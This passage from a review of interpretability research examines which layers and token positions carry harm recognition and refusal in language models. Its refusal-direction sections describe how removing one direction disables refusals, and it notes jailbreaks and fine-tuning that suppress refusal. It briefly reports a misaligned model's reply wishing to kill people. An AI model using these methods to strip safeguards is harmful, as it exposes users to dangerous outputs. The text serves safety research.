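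The figures for ROME overstate the case. Its edits achieved more than 96 percent of the possible improvement, on average, at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and several other goals, such as erasing a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points.

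The study's hypothesis is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer can override information that the model has accumulated at others. Causal tracing may still correctly identify the states that carry a fact, but a successful edit doesn't confirm that it has. The study covers only short factual completions in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended this argument to preference training. They selected 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads, choosing those whose outputs best allowed a classifier to distinguish true answers from false ones. Adding a simple steering vector at these heads made the model's answers more truthful and informative than doing the same at 16 random heads. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the selected heads are special.

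The advantage of the selected heads largely disappeared when Wang and Veitch used better edits, trained with IPO, a method closely related to DPO, and restricted to a given set of heads. Random sets of heads then often worked as well as the selected ones, and both did nearly as well as tuning the attention output in every layer. A location can therefore look special only because a weak intervention happens to suit it.

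They also trained edits at 24 randomly chosen single heads, and five matched the fully tuned model. At that rate, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would each be enough on their own. The other 19 did less well, so not every head works as well, but a successful edit at one head doesn't show that truthfulness is located only there.

### Later layers that compensate

Removing a component can also be a misleading test of its role. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer in a language model causes another to compensate. It also found that late MLP layers normally reduce the score of the most likely token. If removing a component lowers that score, these layers may reduce it less, hiding part of the damage. The compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach this kind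 of robustness.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much the rest of a network compensates when a single attention head is removed. If a head directly adds 2 logits to the right answer, but removing it lowers the answer's logit by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up the other 1.5. In Pythia-1B, the network partly compensated for many heads, especially those in later layers. This happened even for heads in the last layer, which are followed only by the final normalisation and the unembedding. The unembedding is linear and can't compensate, so the normalisation must do so by rescaling what remains.

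An ablation can therefore underestimate what training changed at a layer. This could be why Llama-2-7B kept refusing after Sharma and Trivedi replaced up to four of its layers with base layers, or its preference for refusing may have been strong enough to survive the loss. Measuring the logit margin between refusing and complying could distinguish these explanations. The margin should fall by about the replaced layers' direct contribution if the preference was strong enough, and by less if the remaining layers compensated.

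## Where models recognise harm and where they refuse

Researchers studying refusal often look for a model's "safety layers", but the phrase is ambiguous. It can mean the layers where harmful and harmless requests become distinguishable, the layers where a signal forms that leads to refusal, or the layers where words like "Sorry" become more likely than the alternatives.

A variation on the four-layer toy network separates these meanings. Suppose layer 1 of the base model writes 1 into a "harm" coordinate whenever a request is harmful, but no later layer reads it. Training makes layer 2 copy that coordinate into a "refusal" coordinate, and makes layer 4 turn the refusal coordinate into a higher score for "Sorry". A classifier can then detect harmful requests after layer 1 in both models, but the refusal signal appears only in the trained model, at layer 2. The logit lens decodes "Sorry" at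 layer 4. Someone who used the classifier to find "safety layers" would therefore pick layer 1, which training did not change.

### Telling harmful requests apart

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers at every layer to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones, using the hidden state at the prompt's last token. They tested base and chat models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was near chance on the token embeddings, approached 80 percent after the first layer and passed 95 percent a few layers later. The classifiers did about as well on base models as on chat models, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining.

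The data support the weaker conclusion that base models represent the two sets of prompts differently. The harmful requests came from three safety benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the ordinary ones, so the sets may differ in style and topic as well as in harm. The chance-level result on the embeddings doesn't rule this out, because before the first layer the vector at the last token contains nothing about the rest of the prompt. Once attention has mixed in the other tokens, a classifier can use any word that is more common in one set. Harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a process on a computer, would make a harder test.

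The apparent depth also depends on the classifier. In a second test, Zhou and colleagues added jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, as a third class. These are the accuracies of a linear classifier and a small neural network:

| Model | Classifier | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 4 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | linear | 0.853 | 0.909 | 0.984 | 0.993 |
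| Llama-2-7B chat | neural network | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | linear | 0.318 | 0.613 | 0.960 | 0.996 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | neural network | 0.973 | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Llama-3-70B Instruct | linear | 0.722 | 0.767 | 0.902 | 0.971 |
| Llama-3-70B Instruct | neural network | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.987 |

After one layer of Mistral, the linear classifier performed at chance while the neural network was almost perfect. The information was already there, but not in a form that a linear classifier could use. A study that looks for a direction in the residual stream would therefore place harm recognition in a later layer than one that allows nonlinear classifiers.

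Zhou and colleagues also take the classifier's high accuracy on jailbreaks as evidence that the early layers still recognise these prompts as harmful. But many jailbreaks contain odd suffixes or role-play templates, which a classifier can detect without information about harm. A more informative test would be to train the classifier only on plain requests and check whether it labels jailbreaks as harmful.

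*Harmfulness directions in OLMo* tracks how a model represents harm across its training checkpoints, rather than comparing only a base and a chat model. It uses layer 15 for every checkpoint because that layer best separates harmful from harmless prompts in the instruction-tuned checkpoint. Using one layer keeps the comparison simple, but it would understate the signal in any earlier checkpoint that represented harm best at a different layer.

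### A block found by scaling weights

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* defines safety layers as a small block of neighbouring layers in the middle of the network that are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. It first compares how the vectors for the two kinds of request vary across layers. To find the ends of the block, it then scales the weights of chosen layers and observes the effect on over-rejection, the refusal of harmless requests. Amplifying layers involved in safety should increase over-rejection, while including unrelated layers should weaken this effect.

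The resulting blocks are:

| Model | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | 6–14 of 32 | 0.19–0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 6–12 of 32 | 0.19–0.38 |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 of 32 | 0.34–0.47 |
| Gemma-2B | 6–11 of 18 | 0.33–0.61 |

In the two Llama models, the classifiers already work well before these blocks begin. The results are compatible because a classifier can use information that does not affect the model's answer, whereas scaling tests whether a layer's output affects refusals. The blocks also overlap with layers 8 to 11, which had a slight advantage when Zong and colleagues transplanted refusal between models.

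However, scaling a layer's output doesn't show what training changed. Amplifying a layer strengthens all of its output, including features from pretraining that a later refusal mechanism uses. In the variation on the toy network, doubling layer 1's output would strengthen the refusal even though training didn't change that layer.

The paper also proposes freezing the safety layers during later fine-tuning so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests. Success would be good evidence that the paper located these layers correctly only if freezing other blocks of the same size protected the model less.

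### Computing a refusal direction

The most common way to find a refusal signal is to subtract one average state from another. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. For each layer $\ell$ and token position $i$, they computed

$$r_{\ell,i}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmful}}}h_{\ell,i}(x)-\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmless}}}h_{\ell,i}(x).$$

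The positions are the chat-template tokens that follow the user's request, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens gives 160 candidate vectors.

To choose among the candidates, Arditi and colleagues needed a quick measure of refusal. They added up the probabilities of the few tokens that usually open a model's refusals and took the log-odds of the total $P$:

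$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The refusal measure is zero when a refusal opening is as likely as all other openings combined. They then tested each candidate vector on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless requests. They chose the vector whose removal from the residual stream lowered the measure most on harmful requests. To qualify, a vector had to push the measure above zero on harmless requests when added, and leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged when removed.

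A further rule excluded vectors from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might just correspond to a word like "I". The rule makes sense for finding a refusal signal rather than refusal words, but it means the search cannot locate refusal in those layers.

In all 13 models, removing the chosen direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. The chosen vectors came from these depths:

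| Family | Sizes | Relative depth, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.8B, 7B, 14B, 72B | 0.63, 0.53, 0.58, 0.78 |
| Yi | 6B, 34B | 0.63, 0.62 |
| Gemma | 2B, 7B | 0.56, 0.50 |
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 0.44, 0.65, 0.26 |
| Llama 3 | 8B, 70B | 0.38, 0.31 |

The spread within Llama 2 is a warning against carrying a relative depth over from one model to another, even in the same family.

These numbers give the layer the vector came from, which may not be where refusal forms. The search returns only the best candidate, even if neighbouring layers did nearly as well. Removing the direction affects every layer and token position, so its success shows that the direction matters somewhere in the network but not where. Adding the direction is more informative about depth because it acts at only one layer. A signal at that layer is enough to cause refusal, although a signal at other layers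 might be too.

The choice of layer was also fragile in Llama-3-70B. Adding the vector at the chosen layer raised the average log-odds on harmless requests to just 0.126, or a probability of about 53 percent. A slightly stricter rule would have disqualified this vector and might have changed the reported depth.

*COSMIC* (2025), another method for finding refusal directions, also takes its candidate directions from the last five template tokens. It chooses the layer and token position separately for removing refusal and for adding it, so the best layer for each can differ within the same model.

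### Harm at one token, refusal at another

The difference of means has a more basic problem. Chat models refuse nearly all the harmful requests in such a comparison and answer nearly all the harmless ones, so the resulting vector can reflect harm, refusal or both. Suppose a state is roughly

$$h = c + H\,v_{\text{harm}} + R\,v_{\text{refuse}},$$

where $H$ is 1 for a harmful request and $R$ is 1 if the model refuses. If $H$ and $R$ always agree, the difference of means is $v_{\text{harm}}+v_{\text{refuse}}$, and no amount of such data can separate the two.

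*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares requests the model refused with requests it didn't, all from one dataset. This brings the resulting vector closer to $v_{\text{refuse}}$, but it still contains some of $v_{\text{harm}}$ if the refused requests were more harmful on average.

To separate harm from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They examined the hidden states of instruction-tuned models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, at two token positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, the states clustered by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model answered lay close to other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template tokens after the instruction, the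 states clustered by whether the model refused, so a harmful request that the model answered lay close to harmless ones that it answered.

Only a few template tokens separate these two positions, but averaging over them would mix the two signals. Token position also mattered in Arditi and colleagues' search. The best vector came from the last token in nine of the 13 models. In Yi 6B and both Llama 3 models, it came from the marker that closes the user's turn, immediately after the instruction.

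Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two directions have different effects. They asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Steering along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though it made the models refuse the same kind of request when the question was left out.

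The result for the harm direction is convincing, because a vector that only triggered refusal phrases would not produce "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is less clear, because such a vector might promote "No", which is itself a negative word. The answer therefore doesn't show that the model's assessment of the request stayed the same. A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* asked whether answering "No" counts as refusing at all, and the reply was that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal tokens.

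An example from Arditi and colleagues could fit either view. After they added their vector, Gemma-7B refused to list the benefits of yoga and said that yoga can be dangerous. The vector may have included a harm component that changed how the model represented yoga. Alternatively, it may only have started the refusal, and the model then wrote a plausible reason for it.

Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harm signal largely intact. A detector based on Qwen2's own harm signal identified 75 percent of jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to detect unsafe content. *HARC* reports that other jailbreaks suppress the harm signal instead, before the model starts its reply.

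Fine-tuning can also separate recognising harm from refusing. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the harm signal hardly changed, so the training must have acted mainly on how the models use that signal. They add on their project page that the training had little effect on the refusal signal either. If so, the refusal signal at the last prompt token no longer predicts what the model does, and the important changes must be in the later layers or in how the model processes the reply.

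These experiments separate harm and refusal by token position but don't establish their order across layers. Attention lets a later token use the harm signal at any layer after the one that produced it, so a classifier that detects harm at layer 4 doesn't show that refusal starts to form at layer 5.

### One direction or several

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) challenges the idea of a single direction. It searches for whole regions of directions that control refusal, in the form of a cone,

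$$\{\lambda_1b_1+\dots+\lambda_kb_k:\ \lambda_i\ge0\},$$

where the vectors $b_i$ are at right angles to each other. The search found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models it covered, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To check them, the paper sampled 256 directions from each cone and measured the effect of removing each direction.

An optimiser found these cones by searching for directions that affect refusal. Wang and Veitch showed for truthfulness that optimised edits can change a behaviour even at places in the model with no special role in it. The cones therefore show that many directions can control refusal, but not that the model normally uses all of them.

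*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examines 11 types of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, beyond the model's abilities, or too vague. Each type had its own direction, and the directions for safety and content policy were relatively similar. Steering along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing harmless requests. The paper attributes this to a core of features shared by all refusals, with further features for each category that shape how the model words its refusal.

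Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions were fairly consistent across categories of risk, while harm directions varied more. This is compatible with the 11 distinct refusal directions in the other paper, because they compared only harmful requests, and those 11 directions differed most between safety refusals and refusals for unrelated reasons.

Llama 2 may also have a way of refusing that doesn't depend on the single direction. Arditi and colleagues found that removing the direction had much less effect on Llama 2 models when they were given their default system prompt, which contains safety instructions. The wording of the prompt doesn't fully explain this, since giving the same prompt to Qwen models made no significant difference.

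If several directions can produce a refusal, they may be strongest at different depths. Comparing the single best layer before and after training could then show a large shift even if two similarly effective layers had only swapped ranks.

### From a signal to refusal words

Zhou and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the last token of each prompt. In Llama-2-7B chat, the first layers decoded to meaningless tokens. Between layers 16 and 24 of 32, the decoded tokens took on a positive tone for ordinary requests and a negative tone for harmful ones. In the remaining layers, the opening words of an answer or a refusal gradually replaced these tokens.

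In the base model, both kinds of request decoded to the same formatting words, such as "answer". Zhou and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplies the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, and that alignment training connects this distinction to a positive or negative response.

This matches what Zhao and colleagues found when they trained models to accept harmful requests, but the comparison between the base and chat models isn't fully controlled. The chat model received its official template, which signals that an assistant's reply comes next, while the base model's prompts ended with a line break. The template could therefore account for some of the difference. The layers where the tone appears could also be where the raw lens starts to work, in which case the refusal signal may already be present in earlier layers in a form the lens can't decode.

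To test whether these middle layers matter for safety, Zhou and colleagues measured how consistent the decoded tokens were across $N$ harmful requests. They took the five most likely tokens for each request and selected the set $T_\ell$ of the $k=5$ tokens that appeared most often. With $f_\ell(t)$ for the number of requests where token $t$ appeared, the consistency is

$$C_\ell=\frac1k\sum_{t\in T_\ell}\frac{f_\ell(t)}{N}.$$

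Across seven chat models, those with higher consistency tended to comply less. The correlation was −0.516 for plain harmful requests, which could easily be chance with so few models, and −0.810 for jailbreaks, with a p-value of about 0.03. A model that starts nearly every refusal with the same phrase would also score high on consistency, so the measure may reflect uniform wording more than a mechanism that keeps the model safe.

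They also replaced the state at one late-middle layer of a harmful request with the corresponding state from an ordinary request. Compliance rose by 67 percentage points in Vicuna-7B, but by less than 2 points in the two Llama 2 chat models. The replacement affected only the last token, so the later layers could still use attention to retrieve information about harm from the rest of the prompt. The small effect in Llama 2 suggests either that its refusals rely on that information or that its later layers can correct a disturbed state.

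### What the training objective changes

Researchers have also compared the refusal directions that different training objectives produce in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They trained the base models on matched data, with 16,000 general examples and 4,000 safety examples, using ordinary SFT, SFT with reasoning written by a stronger model, or ORPO, a preference-training method. In all three models, the directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training on reasoning.

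Even with the same architecture and safety examples, models trained by different methods also differed in how the gap between their average harmful and harmless states changed across layers. In Llama, the gap peaked at layers 20 to 24 of 32 after ordinary SFT but had no clear peak after ORPO or training on reasoning. In Qwen, it peaked at layers 22 to 27 of 36 after SFT and 22 to 30 after ORPO, but rose gradually after training on reasoning.

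Patching the residual stream had the largest effect in the late layers under every objective, as expected, because the stream accumulates the outputs of earlier layers. In Gemma and Qwen, steering worked better where the gap between the average states was largest than where patching had the most effect.

The layer with the largest difference between states isn't always the best one for influencing refusal. Arditi and colleagues' best vector for Llama-3-8B came from a relative depth of 0.38, much earlier than the peak at 0.63 to 0.75 in the SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B. The models and their training differ, but the results also differ because Arditi and colleagues chose the vector with the most useful effect on refusal, while the peak is where the difference between states is largest.

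### Losing alignment to insecure code

Later training can also undo alignment. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning a chat model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that the model is losing its previous alignment rather than learning new bad behaviour. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model after further fine-tuning on insecure code.

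One test measured the probability that each of the three models gave to a reply in which an assistant wishes it could kill dangerous people. The base and insecure-code models gave it similar probabilities, both much higher than the instruction-tuned model's. After the words "I wish I could", the instruction-tuned model strongly favoured words like "help", while the other two spread their probability more widely, including over "control" and "erase". Giordani reports the same pattern across datasets.

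Similar outputs don't prove that the insecure-code model has returned to the base model's internal processing. Giordani therefore also compares the three models' states layer by layer and reports that alignment starts to degrade at identifiable layers, with the changes compounding from there. One way to quantify such erosion is to take the average change from the base to the instruction-tuned model at each layer and measure how much of it remains:

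$$a_\ell=\bar h^{\text{instruct}}_\ell-\bar h^{\text{base}}_\ell,\qquad s_\ell=\frac{(\bar h^{\text{insecure}}_\ell-\bar h^{\text{base}}_\ell)\cdot a_\ell}{\|a_\ell\|^2}.$$

An $s_\ell$ of 1 means the change is intact, and 0 means it has disappeared along this direction. If $s_\ell$ first fell at layer 20 on identical inputs, that would point to a change at or before that layer. Even at $s_\ell=0$, the insecure-code model could still be far from the base model, because it may have moved in other directions.

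Giordani also compared the gradients from two datasets that had the same insecure code in the assistant's replies but different framing from the user. In one, the user gave an educational context, and earlier work had found that training on this version doesn't cause broad misbehaviour. The gradients were similar within each dataset but often unrelated or opposed between the two.

The word "opposed" may overstate this. Giordani subtracted the mean before comparing the gradients. If that mean was taken over both datasets combined, any consistent difference would make the two groups look opposed. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. The test also used only the last attention output matrix, so it provides no evidence about the depth at which alignment erodes.

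### The first tokens of the reply

Depth can also refer to a position in the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which studies base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, finds that standard safety training has most of its effect on the first few tokens the model writes. The change in a reply's log-probability is a sum over its tokens,

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t\ln\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

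so one can compare how much each position contributes. If nearly all of the difference comes from the first few terms, the aligned model will continue a harmful reply much as the base model would once the opening is in place.

Most layer studies examine the last token of the prompt, whose final-layer state produces the first token of the reply. They therefore measure safety training at the position where its effect is likely to be greatest. A late layer that strongly promotes "Sorry" at that position may have no similar effect forty tokens into a harmful answer.

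The paper also suggests protecting the early token positions during later fine-tuning with a loss that limits how much the model's predictions can change there. It notes that token position is only one possible dimension of safety depth.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests whether a different order of training examples produces deeper alignment. It measures how strongly training suppressed each of the first 128 tokens in 200 unsafe replies. The new method suppressed them about three times as much in total as standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 9.0 with the new method and 3.3 with DPO.

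Standard DPO already suppressed unsafe tokens in the later positions, and the new method increased suppression there by nearly the same factor as overall. It therefore mostly strengthened the existing pattern instead of shifting it towards later tokens, although the paper describes the result as much deeper alignment. The extra strength is still useful, and the paper reports better resistance to attacks that supply the start of a harmful reply.

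A model may still represent harm late in a reply even if the words it is writing don't show it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. The model's states at these tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text much more clearly than its states at the generated words, and the distinction became clearer as the reply grew longer. Inserting even a single "assistant" token distinguished the two far better than inserting a line break.

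Template tokens thus seem to gather information about safety both before and during a reply. A researcher who examined only the generated words might find no layer with a strong harm signal and wrongly conclude that the model had stopped representing harm. The opposite mistake is possible with the user's message, where the Jacobian lens decoded warnings before the reply began.

### Depth by measure

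Llama-2-7B chat has results for all the main measures, and they follow the expected order through the layers. Linear classifiers separate the kinds of request first, and the layers sensitive to scaling come next. The best refusal direction comes from the end of that block, and words with a positive or negative tone become decodable last. This order is consistent with recognition leading to a refusal signal and then to refusal words, but it combines results from different experiments and doesn't show that each step causes the next.

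The table gives relative depths. Differences in how studies count layers can shift most of them by one layer, or about 0.03 in a 32-layer model.

| Measure | Llama-2-7B chat | Llama-3-8B Instruct | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier passes 95 percent on three kinds of prompt | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.03–0.13 (8 models) |
| Scaling weights affects over-refusal | 0.19–0.44 | 0.19–0.38 | Phi-3-mini: 0.34–0.47; Gemma-2B: 0.33–0.61 |
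| Source of the best refusal direction | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.26–0.78 (11 models) |
| Largest gap between harmful and harmless states after SFT | – | – | Llama-3.1-8B: 0.63–0.75; Qwen3-8B: 0.61–0.75 |
| Logit lens decodes words with a positive or negative tone | 0.50–0.75 | – | – |
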